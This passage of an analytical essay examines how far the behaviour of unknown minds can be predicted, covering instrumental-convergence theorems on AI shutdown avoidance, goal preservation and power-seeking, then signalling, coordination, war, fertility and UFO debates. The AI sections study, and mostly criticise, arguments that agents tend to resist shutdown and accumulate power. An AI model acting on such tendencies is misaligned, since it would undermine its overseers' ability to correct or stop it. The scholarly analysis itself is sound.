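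This is a counting argument, which treats an outcome as likely because most of the possibilities lead to it. Its result depends on what one counts as a possibility. Thorstad shows this by replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states in which the agent could settle, the small case has twelve final states, and the best of them is in Dreamland in ten out of twelve arrangements. By the same reasoning that led to shutdown avoidance, most agents would enter Dreamland.

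A defender could accept this, but then designers could apparently make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. The more natural reply is that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, so they should not count ten times. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but points out that it no longer relies on counting alone, because it assumes something about which differences the agent cares about. If an agent has goals in the outside world, it seems reasonable to assume that it would see many differences among the things it could do there and few among its dreams. This assumption, which is not part of the theorem, restores the tendency to avoid shutdown.

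Thorstad also questions whether rearranging an agent's rewards is relevant to real agents. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If blackmail and murder are added with still lower values, three-quarters of the possible rearrangements give a crime the highest value. That does not mean he narrowly escaped being a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Counting rearrangements may be a fair starting point for a forecaster who knows nothing about how an agent acquired its goals, but when people have trained the agent, the forecaster has to ask which goals that training makes likely.

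Turner and colleagues' results are about optimal agents, and they leave extending them to trained systems for later work. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Some readers have taken them to claim more than this.

### How strong the tendency is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks how much one could predict about an agent, Sia, whose desires are random. The strength of her desire for each complete way the world might turn out is drawn at random, independently of the others and with the same average. She can care about her actions as well as their results, so she might dislike interrupting her calculation of pi to seize a power station.

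In a single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the acts are. With three acts on offer, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one, and with four, at least 12.5%. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or intelligence, but he does find three other biases.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with one certain result is a single random draw, which may be very high or very low. The value of an act with many possible results is an average of several draws, so it is usually middling and less likely to be the highest when there are three or more acts. The effect can be mild. In Gallow's example, Sia's chances of choosing each of the three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

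She will also tend to keep her desires, at least in simple cases. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. The three possible results are *a* with her present desires, *b* with her present desires, and *a* with the new ones. If each is equally likely to be the one she now likes best, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

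Finally, Sia favours acts that lead to more choices later. In a game that offers her ten different prizes, one a day, and ends when she takes one, the first prize is her favourite only one time in ten. She therefore waits on the first day nine times out of ten. The shutdown example uses the same arithmetic. Gallow and Turner agree more about the mathematics than about what it predicts.

Gallow warns that having more choices is not the same as staying alive or gaining power. In his example, Sia, an agent with random desires, chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. She is more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible plans than stopping. A bias towards having more choices can therefore make an agent avoid being switched off in one decision and risk its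 life in another, so a forecaster has to know a good deal about the decision.

Even the tendency to keep one's goals is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require it. If they are right, an agent can drop its goal without making a mistake. An agent that always chooses the option it expects to best serve its present goals would still usually keep them, but a forecaster would have to know that the agent chooses this way.

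Something can also be useful without being worth pursuing. A fortune would help Gallow achieve many of his aims, but he won't try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more highly. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) rests on the hypothesis that strategic, intelligent agents will by default have incentives to gain and keep power. Gallow cautions that an "incentive" can mean either that an agent would benefit from having something or that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it, and only the latter predicts behaviour. Some people reply that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so nobody can say that the drawbacks will be small without assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems too strong where the drawback is the use of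 time or materials, which an abler agent can generally save, but it holds for drawbacks such as harm to others.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the convergence thesis. Tarsney defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will choose it with probability one. Gallow objected that some definitions make the value of power trivial. Tarsney replies that his results have consequences, because an agent may accept a risk of something it dislikes to reach the more powerful position.

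Most real choices are between positions that each offer some possibilities the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank the two positions in every such pair and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. In the other, it can raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest.

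An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one terrible does better in the first position, where it can avoid the terrible outcome for certain, than in the second, where its chance of avoiding it is only 5/6. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and the others worthless should choose the second position, where its chance of getting what it wants is 1/2 instead of 1/3. A forecaster therefore has to know whether the agent is easy or hard to please, but need not know what pleases it.

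The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position is better for any goal. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most useful for predicting agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may be of little use for predicting agents in a world where many hold power, since seeking more there is risky and means giving up other things they value. He adds that more power for one agent need not mean less for others. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept any suggestion, any of them can determine the toppings. Their power conflicts only when they want different things and will not defer.

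None of this makes a particular act likely. Gallow points out that a person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to choose either. Tarsney replies that a forecaster worried about a catastrophe does not need to show that it is more likely than not, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming. That is a fair point, but his theorems do not show that the chance is that high, since he does not claim that real systems will have random goals.

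### What physics, cost and competition impose

An agent's circumstances limit what it can do, whatever it wants, so some of its behaviour can be predicted without a theory of its mind. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so unless our physics is wrong, a civilisation with settlements at both ends would wait about 200,000 years for one to answer a question from the other. These settlements would have to make most decisions without consulting each other, however intelligent their members were.

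The resources an action requires support weaker predictions. Bostrom argues that once an agent can build a spacecraft that copies itself, it can settle much of the reachable universe with only the resources needed for one successful launch. Even a slight use for more resources would then justify expanding. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers that planned for the planet and defences that guarded it. Bostrom expects the result to be a roughly spherical region of settlement, growing at some fraction of the speed of light. If the technology requires a lot of resources, the agent may sensibly put nothing into expansion. An agent that starts late may also find that others have taken everything. An agent that objects to expansion itself might not expand even if doing so required few resources.

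Competition can make a population predictable even when its members have very different goals. Suppose that 99 civilisations each keep to a single settlement, while another starts with one and doubles its number every thousand years. After ten thousand years it has 1,024 settlements, so a settlement picked at random has a 91% chance of belonging to it, even though 99% of civilisations never spread. We can predict this without knowing whether it spread for wealth, converts or solitude. Selection works this way only if agents behave differently, pass those differences on, and survive or multiply at different rates because of them.

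Natural selection gives a forecaster some idea of what evolved aliens would want. Bostrom would not be surprised if they cared about food, temperature, injury, predators and offspring, or, in a social species, about reputation and members who take more than their share. It is harder to guess which particular things they would want. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. An alien that reproduces sexually may well want a mate, but it has no reason to find a human attractive. An AI need not share any of these concerns, because natural selection did not produce it.

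These predictions weaken where agents have slack, meaning more resources than they need to survive. A shop with thin margins must control its costs or close, so a stranger can predict that it controls them. A rich monopoly can run a loss-making magazine for decades because its owner likes the magazine. Hanson expects an old alien civilisation to have slack too. The extreme case is what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. It may still have good reasons to gather resources, but no competitor will replace it if it doesn't. Bostrom suggests that it might even refuse to develop a useful technology because of an old promise, or because it fears the damage the resulting weapons could do if it ever broke apart. Slack can also run out, but a wasteful agent with large reserves may last a very long time before scarcity forces it to change, and an observer who does not know the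 size of the reserves cannot predict when.

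## How signalling and coordination produce odd collective conduct

The intentional stance can fail for a group even when it works for every member. Suppose three town councillors each rank three projects. The first prefers the bridge to the school and the school to the road. The second prefers the school, then the road, then the bridge, and the third prefers the road, then the bridge, then the school. If they vote on two projects at a time, the bridge beats the school by two votes to one, the school beats the road, and the road beats the bridge, so the council has no consistent ranking even though every councillor does. If the chair starts with the bridge and the school and then puts the winner against the road, the council builds the road. If she starts with the school and the road, it builds the bridge. The result therefore depends mainly on the order the chair chooses, and an observer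 can't treat it as what the council wants.

The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles in majority preferences in 1785. Groups also do things that nearly all their members regret. Hanson's examples are societies that fight wars and stop having children. Signalling and coordination can both lead to such conduct even when nobody behaves foolishly.

### Spence's model of schooling

Signalling is behaviour that uses up money, effort or other resources to show others a hidden quality or intention. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be. In his example, less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2. Schooling teaches them nothing useful, but an amount y of it costs a less able worker y in money and effort, and a more able worker only y/2.

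Suppose the employer believes that workers with at least a certain amount of schooling, y*, are able and that the rest are not. He pays the first group 2 and the second group 1. Since pay rises only at y*, every worker chooses either no schooling or exactly y*.

1. A less able worker ends up with 1 if he skips school and 2 − y* if he attends. He skips it if y* is more than 1.
2. An able worker ends up with 1 if she skips school and 2 − y*/2 if she attends. She attends if y* is less than 2.
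3. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the able attend. The employer finds that his belief was right and has no reason to change it.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 is therefore an equilibrium. A requirement of 1.9 identifies able workers no better than one of 1.1, but it leaves each of them with 1.05 instead of 1.45. If half the workers are able and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. Everybody would prefer that to any of these equilibria, yet, as Spence remarks, "No one is acting irrationally as an individual." Able workers can gain from signalling if they are rare. If only one worker in five is able, everyone would get 1.2 without signalling, which is less than the 1.45 able workers are left with under a requirement of 1.1.

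The same workers can behave quite differently if employers hold other beliefs. Suppose again that half the workers are able. An employer who assumes that unschooled applicants are an average mixture pays them 1.5. If he pays 2 only to applicants with 1.5 units of schooling, nobody gets any schooling. If he instead assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units is less able and that the rest are an average mixture, all the workers get 0.4 units and their schooling reveals nothing about their ability.

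In Spence's model, the employer can also see whether an applicant is a man or a woman. Even if men and women have the same abilities and the same costs, the education requirement may settle at 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women. An outsider could not explain the difference by studying the women themselves.

In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a rule for interpreting unexpected signals that narrows these possibilities. Suppose the requirement is 1.9 units of schooling and an applicant has 1.2. A less able worker would not get that much schooling even if it convinced employers he was able, because he would end up with 0.8 instead of 1. Employers should therefore conclude that the applicant is able and pay 2. Repeating the argument leaves only the lowest requirement that keeps the less able out, just above 1. The rule predicts the amount of schooling if employers reason this way about applicants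 they have never met and the forecaster knows what schooling costs each kind of worker.

Any activity could serve as the display if it is easier for the able and people can do it in suitable amounts, so the rule doesn't predict schooling in particular. Spence points out that if schooling came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not deter the less able and three would be too burdensome for the able. Someone who knows that a society's members have hidden qualities worth showing can reasonably expect some demanding display, but needs to know the society's history to say what it will be.

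### Costly signals in animals

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested a similar idea about animals: a peacock's tail impresses peahens because it is a handicap that only a male in good condition can bear. Many biologists doubted that this could work until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. In his model, as in Spence's, signals can be honest if the same signal burdens a weaker individual more than a stronger one.

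Thomson's gazelles often leap high into the air when predators approach, which seems a waste of energy. Clare FitzGibbon and John Fanshawe reported in 1988 that African wild dogs tended to chase the gazelles that leapt less often. This fits the idea that leaping shows a gazelle's ability to escape.

Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argued in 2020 that biologists have misread Grafen's model as support for handicaps, since honest signallers need not sacrifice much as long as cheating would not be worthwhile. The same is true in Spence's example, where any schooling requirement above 1 would keep less able workers out even if schooling cost able workers nothing. An observer who looks only for visible waste may therefore miss some signals.

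Animal displays also vary greatly in form, even within a single species. Male Vogelkop bowerbirds in New Guinea build stick structures to attract females. Jared Diamond reported in 1986 that males in some mountain ranges build huts and decorate them with colourful fruit and flowers, while males in others build towers without huts and choose drab objects such as snail shells. These populations have much the same bodies and needs.

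### Several ways to act in step

In a coordination problem, the result for each depends on all acting in step. Suppose two neighbouring towns are each about to build a railway and must choose a gauge. Wide track is better, but the lines are useless unless they connect. Each cell gives the first town's benefit and then the second's:

| | Second town builds wide | Second town builds narrow |
|---|---|---|
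| **First town builds wide** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First town builds narrow** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both towns to build wide track, and also for both to build narrow, because a town that switched alone would see its payoff drop to 0. A town should build wide only if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to do the same. If each expects the other to build narrow, both will build narrow, even though both would prefer wide. An observer who knows exactly what the towns want therefore still can't tell which track they will choose.

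People often solve such problems without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling described some informal experiments in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked pairs of people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched, and 36 out of 42 people named heads. He also asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such choices focal points, because they stand out to everyone involved. What stands out depends on shared experience. His respondents came from New Haven, whose trains arrive at Grand Central. An observer from another planet could understand the problem perfectly without knowing that the station was special.

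Once people find a solution to a coordination problem, it can persist. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gives the example of the telephone exchange in Oberlin, Ohio, which used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back at once, both would find the line engaged, so it became customary for the original caller to ring back while the other waited. The opposite custom would have worked equally well. Lewis defines a convention as a regularity that everyone follows, expects others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as they do, though another regularity could have served instead. Anyone who had watched a few calls could easily predict who would ring back, but nobody could have deduced the custom from the minds of Oberlin's residents.

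Repeated interaction makes many more patterns of behaviour stable, including wasteful ones. Suppose two neighbours trade every morning, which makes each of them better off by 3 and requires both to turn up. Every afternoon each of them also carries a heavy stone up a hill and down again, which makes them worse off by 1. They both expect that if either skips the stone, neither will come to trade again. Skipping it gains a neighbour 1 today but loses her 2 on every later day (the 3 from trade, less the 1 she gains by not carrying the stone). If she cares enough about the future, she will therefore carry the stone, however pointless she thinks it is. The threat is credible because someone who expects the other to stay at home has no reason to turn up.

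The folk theorem generalises this example. If players are patient enough, repeated play can sustain almost any pattern that gives each of them more on average than they could guarantee themselves alone, though games with more than two players need extra conditions. The neighbours could keep up any ritual that lowers each one's payoff by less than 3, but not one that lowers it by 4, because each would do better to stay at home. The theorem therefore rules out some conduct, but it leaves a forecaster with a huge range of possible customs and no way of choosing among them.

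### A norm that almost nobody believes in

It is harder to explain how a group comes to enforce a custom that its members dislike. Macy notes that game theory can show such enforcement to be an equilibrium, but not how a population reaches it. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) uses a computer model to show one way this might happen. In the model, people who comply only because of social pressure worry about seeming insincere, so they press others to comply as an easy way to signal that they truly believe in the custom.

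The model has 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Five are true believers, who always comply with the norm and press others to comply when they see too much deviance. The other 995 privately oppose the norm, with convictions spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. An opponent complies if the share of its neighbours enforcing the norm, minus the share enforcing deviance, exceeds its conviction. It also enforces the norm if the difference exceeds its conviction by 0.125, equivalent to one more neighbour.

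The five believers can get nearly the whole population to comply if they are next to one another on the grid. Scattering them across it fails. They also fail if everyone can see everyone else, because they are then too few to move anybody. Suppose three believers stand in a row. A sceptic who touches all three is under pressure from three of her eight neighbours, a share of 0.375. That is enough to make her enforce the norm if her conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two-thirds of sceptics. She then adds to the pressure on her own neighbours, and the norm spreads. Eventually enough sceptics enforce it that the believers can stop doing so.

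Links between distant parts of the grid hinder the spread of an unpopular norm, although they usually help news and diseases to spread. When Centola and colleagues randomly redirected more than about 1% of the links, the norm spread less, and above 10% it did not spread at all. Sceptics with distant contacts get a better idea of how unpopular the norm is. They also share fewer neighbours with the agents beside them, so pressure does not build up locally.

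The norm can also collapse when agents really come to believe in it. In one version, this happens to agents who have enforced it for long enough, and they stop pressing others because they no longer need to prove their sincerity. In a typical run, the norm had taken over by step 80 but collapsed around step 560, and by step 600 two-thirds of the population refused to comply.

An observer who inferred the population's goals from its behaviour at step 100 would conclude that it wanted the norm, when almost every member wanted to be rid of it. Even knowing every agent's private opinion would not be enough to predict compliance, because the same opinions lead to universal compliance or almost none depending on which agents are neighbours.

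It is less clear whether real norms work this way. There is good evidence that people misjudge one another's opinions. Studies cited by Centola and colleagues found that students overestimated their peers' comfort with heavy drinking, and that white Americans in the late 1960s greatly overestimated other whites' support for segregation. But a study of vegetarian housing cooperatives found that close local ties made people's estimates more accurate, because friends admitted to one another that they broke the rules. The opposite happens in the model, where agents confide in nobody. Centola and colleagues knew of no study that clearly favoured their mechanism over alternatives, such as people merely imagining that others would punish them.

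### War

The first of Hanson's two examples is war. Fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, so it seems they should always be able to find a better deal. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that such a deal nearly always exists, and asks why states fail to reach it.

Suppose states A and B both want a territory worth 100. In a war, each would have an even chance of winning and would suffer losses worth 10. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, so both would rather accept any division that gives A between 40 and 60 than fight.

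The first of Fearon's two main explanations is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Suppose A has secretly improved its army and knows that its chance of winning is 80%. A now expects 70 from a war, but B still thinks the chances are even and will concede at most 60. A could tell B about its strength, but a weak state would make the same claim to get a better deal, so B has no reason to believe it. To convince B, A may have to use costly signalling, such as mobilising troops or running a real risk of war.

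The second is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war today, but everyone knows A's chance will rise to 90% in ten years. B would then expect to gain nothing from a war, since its 10% chance of winning would only offset its losses from fighting, and A could demand nearly the whole territory. A might promise now to accept half, but nothing would make it keep the promise. B may therefore attack while a war is still worth 40 to it.

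On this account, each state acts sensibly given what it knows, but their combined behaviour looks senseless. The account therefore supports Hanson's point better for a planet with several powers than for a planet with one government. His example also covers wars that harm the country that starts them, and explaining those usually requires looking at who inside the country gains.

Fearon's argument offers little help in predicting particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to it, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and likens explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If a forecaster could see which disputes would end in fighting, the governments involved could presumably see it too, and could settle. The list of explanations has also grown to at least four in Slantchev's *Causes of War* (2005), which adds the cost of keeping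 the peace and disputes over things that the parties cannot divide. A forecaster can say with some confidence that rivals with secrets and no one to enforce their agreements will sometimes fight, but not when or over what.

### Falling births in South Korea

South Korea's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, fell to 0.72 in 2023, well below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep the population steady. Korean parents also spend heavily on private lessons, often at evening cram schools. *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2023) links this spending to the low birth rate. In its model, parents care how well educated their children are compared with other people's. When one family pays for more lessons, the others have to spend more to keep up, which makes each child more expensive.

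Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025), in *Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility*, give a simple version in which all parents are alike and invest time in their children. The number of children they choose is

n = (a − b/(1 − χ)) / ((1 + a)λ)

Here a is how much parents value having children, b is how much they value each child's education, λ is the share of a parent's time that any child takes, and χ is how strongly parents compare their child with others. If a is 1, b is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, parents who make no comparisons have 2.5 children on average. Raising χ to 0.2 reduces this to about 1.9. Parents devote half their time to children in both cases, but those who compare put more of it into each child's education, and no child gets ahead because every family does the same.

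Kim and colleagues fitted a more detailed model to Korean data. When they removed the comparison from the model, the average number of children rose 28%, from 1.92 to 2.45. Childlessness among the poorest fifth of couples fell from 5.2% to 0.2%.

They also looked for direct evidence that families influence one another. Some Korean provinces introduced earlier curfews for cram schools, which mainly reduced spending by rich families, whose children were more likely to attend late at night. Poorer families then spent less too. When the richest 15% of families cut their spending on lessons by 10%, the share of poorer families' spending that went on lessons fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of around 6%. But the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between years, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

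The estimate that births would rise by 28% without the competition is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues kept it in the version published in 2024, but their draft of April 2022 had 15%, and an earlier paper by the same three economists, *Status Externalities and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, had 16%. The estimate also describes women born between 1970 and 1975, who had 1.9 children on average. Even if it applied today, removing the competition would raise the birth rate only from 0.72 to 0.92 children per woman. Other economists blame low birth rates on the expectation that mothers should do most of the childcare. Removing that expectation raises births by 11% in their model, but by only 3% in Kim and colleagues' model.

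Status competition need not involve signalling in Spence's sense, because the lessons may teach useful skills. Kim and colleagues assume they do, and in their model, taxing private lessons and paying parents for each child makes the present generation better off but leaves later generations less skilled and poorer. If the lessons mostly improved entrance exam results instead, cutting them would do little harm. We can't tell from Korean parents' behaviour which is true, so we can't tell from it whether they are wasting their money.

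Korea's low fertility supports Hanson's claim that people can jointly bring about something few of them wanted, but this explanation was offered after fertility had fallen and accounts for only part of the fall. It also does not easily apply to other countries. Mahler and colleagues doubt that any single cause explains low fertility everywhere. Between 2000 and 2022, average fertility rose from 1.31 to 1.55 births per woman in a group of mostly eastern European and German-speaking countries, while it fell sharply in Korea and Chile.

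### Whether signalling explains too much

An explanation that would fit any behaviour can't predict which behaviour will occur. The economist Tyler Cowen pressed Hanson on this in Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018). Hanson had roughly estimated that "well over 90 percent" of human behaviour in rich societies ultimately comes from signalling. Cowen wondered why so many elderly people visit the Minneapolis Institute of Art. He suggested that evolution had given people some very general traits, which combine with modern technology more or less by accident. If so, the details of what Americans do would not really result from signalling "in any direct way at the margin".

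Hanson agreed that nobody evolved to respond to a museum in Minneapolis, but argued that people evolved to notice general cues, such as expense, difficulty and the presence of a potential mate. Art is roughly what is impressive, hard to do and otherwise useless, so it triggers the same responses as older displays did.

This is a reasonable defence of the claim that museum visits are a kind of display, but it doesn't explain why the display involves art rather than mathematics or gardening. Cowen seems to be right about those details, and Spence's model gives no reason to expect otherwise.

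Other parts of the conversation make the theory look too flexible. Cowen asked about introverts, who seem to avoid display, and Hanson replied that they may be showing others that they have little to hide. Hanson also agreed with Cowen's suggestion that even people paid to spend an hour alone might be trying to show their depth. Hanson's example of behaviour that isn't signalling was scratching oneself. If both seeking company and avoiding it count as signals, observing either one is no evidence for the theory.

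A signalling account can be tested if it specifies the quality being displayed, the audience, and what people give up to make the display. The account is wrong if people who lack the quality would give up no more than people who have it and would gain as much, because they would then copy the display. The display should also become rarer when the audience can't see it. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people went along with a group's obviously false judgement, but stopped when they could answer anonymously. Hanson's appeal to evolved cues weakens this second test, because someone who responds to cues automatically might keep displaying in private.

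Hanson thinks that people buy medical care for others partly to show that they care, and that they pay little attention to whether it works because the people watching don't know either. He predicts that if those watching learned which treatments work, givers would switch to them. If people learned this and kept giving the same care, that would be evidence against his explanation.

School-leaving laws allow a sharper test of signalling. Suppose a law makes everybody in Spence's example get at least 0.5 units of schooling. A less able worker who does the minimum now ends up with 0.5, so a requirement of 1.1, which would leave him with 0.9, no longer deters him. The requirement has to rise above 1.5, and able workers must stay in school longer even though the law doesn't compel them to. If schooling only taught skills, such a law should mainly affect the people it compels. In 1986, Kevin Lang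 and David Kropp checked this on American school-leaving laws and found that enrolment also rose among older pupils whom the laws did not cover. In 2004, Arnaud Chevalier and colleagues applied the same test to a later British reform and found little sign of the effect.

These mixed results concern a familiar institution, where researchers knew who was signalling what to whom. A forecaster who suggests that alien visitors might behave oddly to impress somebody knows none of this, so no observation of the visitors' behaviour could count against the suggestion.

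## What probability to give a specific act of an unknown mind

For more than eighty years people have reported objects in the sky that seem to move in ways no known aircraft can. The usual explanations are that witnesses mistake planets, balloons, birds or camera faults for craft, or that people make things up. In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, Lane (2025) wants scholars to take alien visitors more seriously, but agrees that most reports have natural or human causes. Hanson says much the same.

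Hanson and his critics argued over how likely it is that aliens, if they were here, would behave as the reports describe, showing themselves now and then but never announcing themselves. One can discuss this question without deciding whether any report is accurate. The behaviour is hard to forecast because it is quite specific and nobody has undisputed observations of aliens.

### Hanson's four conditions

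In June 2021 Hanson considered four explanations for the hardest UFO cases: error, hoax, a secret organisation on Earth, and aliens. For each explanation, a full comparison needs a prior, which is its probability before considering the UFO reports, and the probability of those reports if the explanation is true. Hanson estimated only the prior for aliens, where he could draw on his work on how civilisations might spread through space.

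The route he thought likeliest begins with life arising on some distant planet and travelling inside rocks to the cluster of young stars in which the Sun formed. Four things then have to be true:

1. Life reached Earth in this way.
2. Another star from the same cluster produced a long-lived, advanced civilisation long before now.
3. That civilisation keeps itself from expanding, tries to stop its siblings from expanding, and came here long ago to wait.
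4. While it waits, it causes or allows encounters like those in the reports.

Hanson gave each of the four conditions a probability of at least 10%, assuming the ones before it hold. Multiplying the four 10% figures gives 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. He regarded this as a minimum because the true values are probably higher and other routes to Earth would add to the total.

A prior probability of 1 in 10,000 is no reason to believe in visitors. Under Bayes' rule, the updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The reports would have to be about 10,000 times more likely with visitors than without them to raise the odds to even.

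Hanson thinks ordinary testimony can be that strong. In a more recent essay, *Aliens are not crazy unlikely*, he puts the prior between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. By comparison, courts convict people of murder, often on testimony alone, even though the prior for an accusation against one of the victim's associates is about 1 in a million. Roughly one death in a thousand is a murder, and roughly a thousand associates might have done it.

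The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss the hypothesis without looking at the evidence, but it is less useful for judging how strong the reports are. Hanson relies on the dozen most solid cases out of about 100,000 official reports. Even if only one report in 10,000 were an error or hoax that impressive, there would be about ten of them.

### Why visitors might show themselves and say nothing

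Hanson's explanation of the visitors' odd conduct starts from the observation that the galaxy looks untouched. Any civilisation able to reach Earth is probably millions of years older than ours, so it has had time to settle and rebuild the whole galaxy. Something must therefore stop every part of that civilisation from expanding. Hanson infers that its members coordinate on a rule against colonies, probably through something like a world government, which would lose control of any colony that became independent. Such a government might make an exception for a trip to a sibling planet whose inhabitants could one day break the rule.

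The surest way to enforce the rule would be to destroy us. Because the visitors haven't, Hanson supposes that they would rather persuade us by gaining status. Most social animals defer to those above them and imitate them, and people have domesticated other species by taking the top place. The visitors could do the same by signalling to humanity that they are peaceful and far more capable than us, provided they hid anything about themselves that we might hate. People would eventually work out what the visitors wanted and go along with it.

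He has also suggested that the plan might be a bad one. In *UFO Stylized Social Facts*, he says the most striking fact about the reported encounters is how little they accomplish. A government without rivals could grow rigid over millions of years, adding new rules to old ones and inventing justifications for waste, as secure empires and monopolies have done on Earth. Its officials here would have little discretion and would carry out a plan drawn up at home ages ago, sending back favourable reports however it was going.

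Each part of this explanation has some parallel in human history, but together the parts can fit a very wide range of behaviour. Some of Hanson's readers objected that a ship parked over New York would impress everybody, and that decades of brief glimpses have plainly failed to win humanity over. One can answer that objection by assuming the visitors are rigid, but the same assumption would answer almost any complaint that their conduct makes no sense.

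### Yudkowsky's objection and Vinding's reply

In a statement that a blog reprinted as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens* (2023), Yudkowsky professes "enormously wide uncertainty" about the psychology of aliens, then asks what various goals would lead them to do here. He argues that visitors who wanted to hide would succeed, since known physics allows surveillance robots about the size of bacteria. If they wanted to help us and didn't mind being seen, people would not be dying of cancer. If they wanted neither to help nor to hide, they would have taken the Solar System apart for its matter and energy. If they wanted status, as in Hanson's theory, he thinks they would have much better methods than generating disreputable stories. He concludes that occasional flights in large visible craft would be the best strategy for very few goals, and unlikely ones.

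This argument has the advantage of starting from goals and abilities, as we do when we predict that a grandmaster will win without predicting the moves. It is a strong argument against the idea that visitors are trying to hide and keep failing, because a more capable agent should fail less often. It is weaker against the idea that visitors are willing to be seen occasionally.

The writer Magnus Vinding later replied that Yudkowsky's options omit several possible motives. Visitors might test our reactions, as biologists do with animals, or get us used to their presence, as primatologists do with apes. They might step in to prevent a nuclear war that would ruin a long study. They could also prefer to stay hidden but make exceptions, which Vinding finds more plausible than a rule never to be seen. There may also be motives nobody has thought of.

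Vinding (2023) argues in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* that alien visitors' most likely single motive is a wish for information, because knowing how life and civilisations develop would serve many goals, such as preparing to meet other expanding civilisations. He gives visitors with this motive a 75% chance of not being plainly visible, because researchers who interfere with their subjects spoil the results. Lane reaches a similar view by assuming that any rational agent will seek resources and its own survival. He expects visitors to gather information secretly and eliminate potential rivals before they become dangerous.

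These are applications of instrumental convergence, and they support complete concealment better than occasional glimpses. Yet Vinding, assuming aliens are here, gives only a 10% chance that they leave no trace, a 30% chance that they are seen occasionally, and a 60% chance that they are plainly visible. He reasons that a long study would leave some traces, either by accident or as part of an experiment. Accidents fit poorly with his view that the visitors' technology would be millions of years ahead of ours, so the 30% seems to depend mostly on deliberate displays. But swapping the 10% and the 30% would lower the estimate only by a factor of three.

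### What our own existence rules out

Vinding also objects to Yudkowsky's appeal to what the great majority of alien minds would do. Many of them might well have used up the Solar System long ago, but we would not exist if they had, so we can rule out those cases and consider only the remaining kinds of visitors.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable kinds of visitor. Of these, 900 would take the Solar System apart before humans evolved, 60 would be plainly visible, 30 would be seen occasionally, and 10 would never be seen. Initially, a visitor has a 3% chance of being a kind that people occasionally see. Because humans did evolve, we can rule out the 900, which raises that chance to 30%, Vinding's figure.

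This reasoning is correct, but it doesn't make it more likely that occasionally visible aliens are here. Suppose that, before we considered our own existence, there was a 1% chance that visitors had come and a 3% chance that any visitors would be occasionally visible. The chance that occasionally visible visitors had come was then 1% × 3%, or 0.03%. Our existence rules out the destructive kinds. This raises the probability that any visitors are occasionally visible from 3% to 30%, but only by cutting the chance that visitors are here at all from 1% to about 0.1%, and 30% of 0.1% is still 0.03%.

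A forecaster can therefore give the conduct a high probability only if the prior for visitors already excludes destructive ones. Hanson's estimate meets this requirement because his third condition includes restraint. So Yudkowsky's point about harvesting the Solar System is a reason to lower the probability of the third condition, and does not affect that of the fourth.

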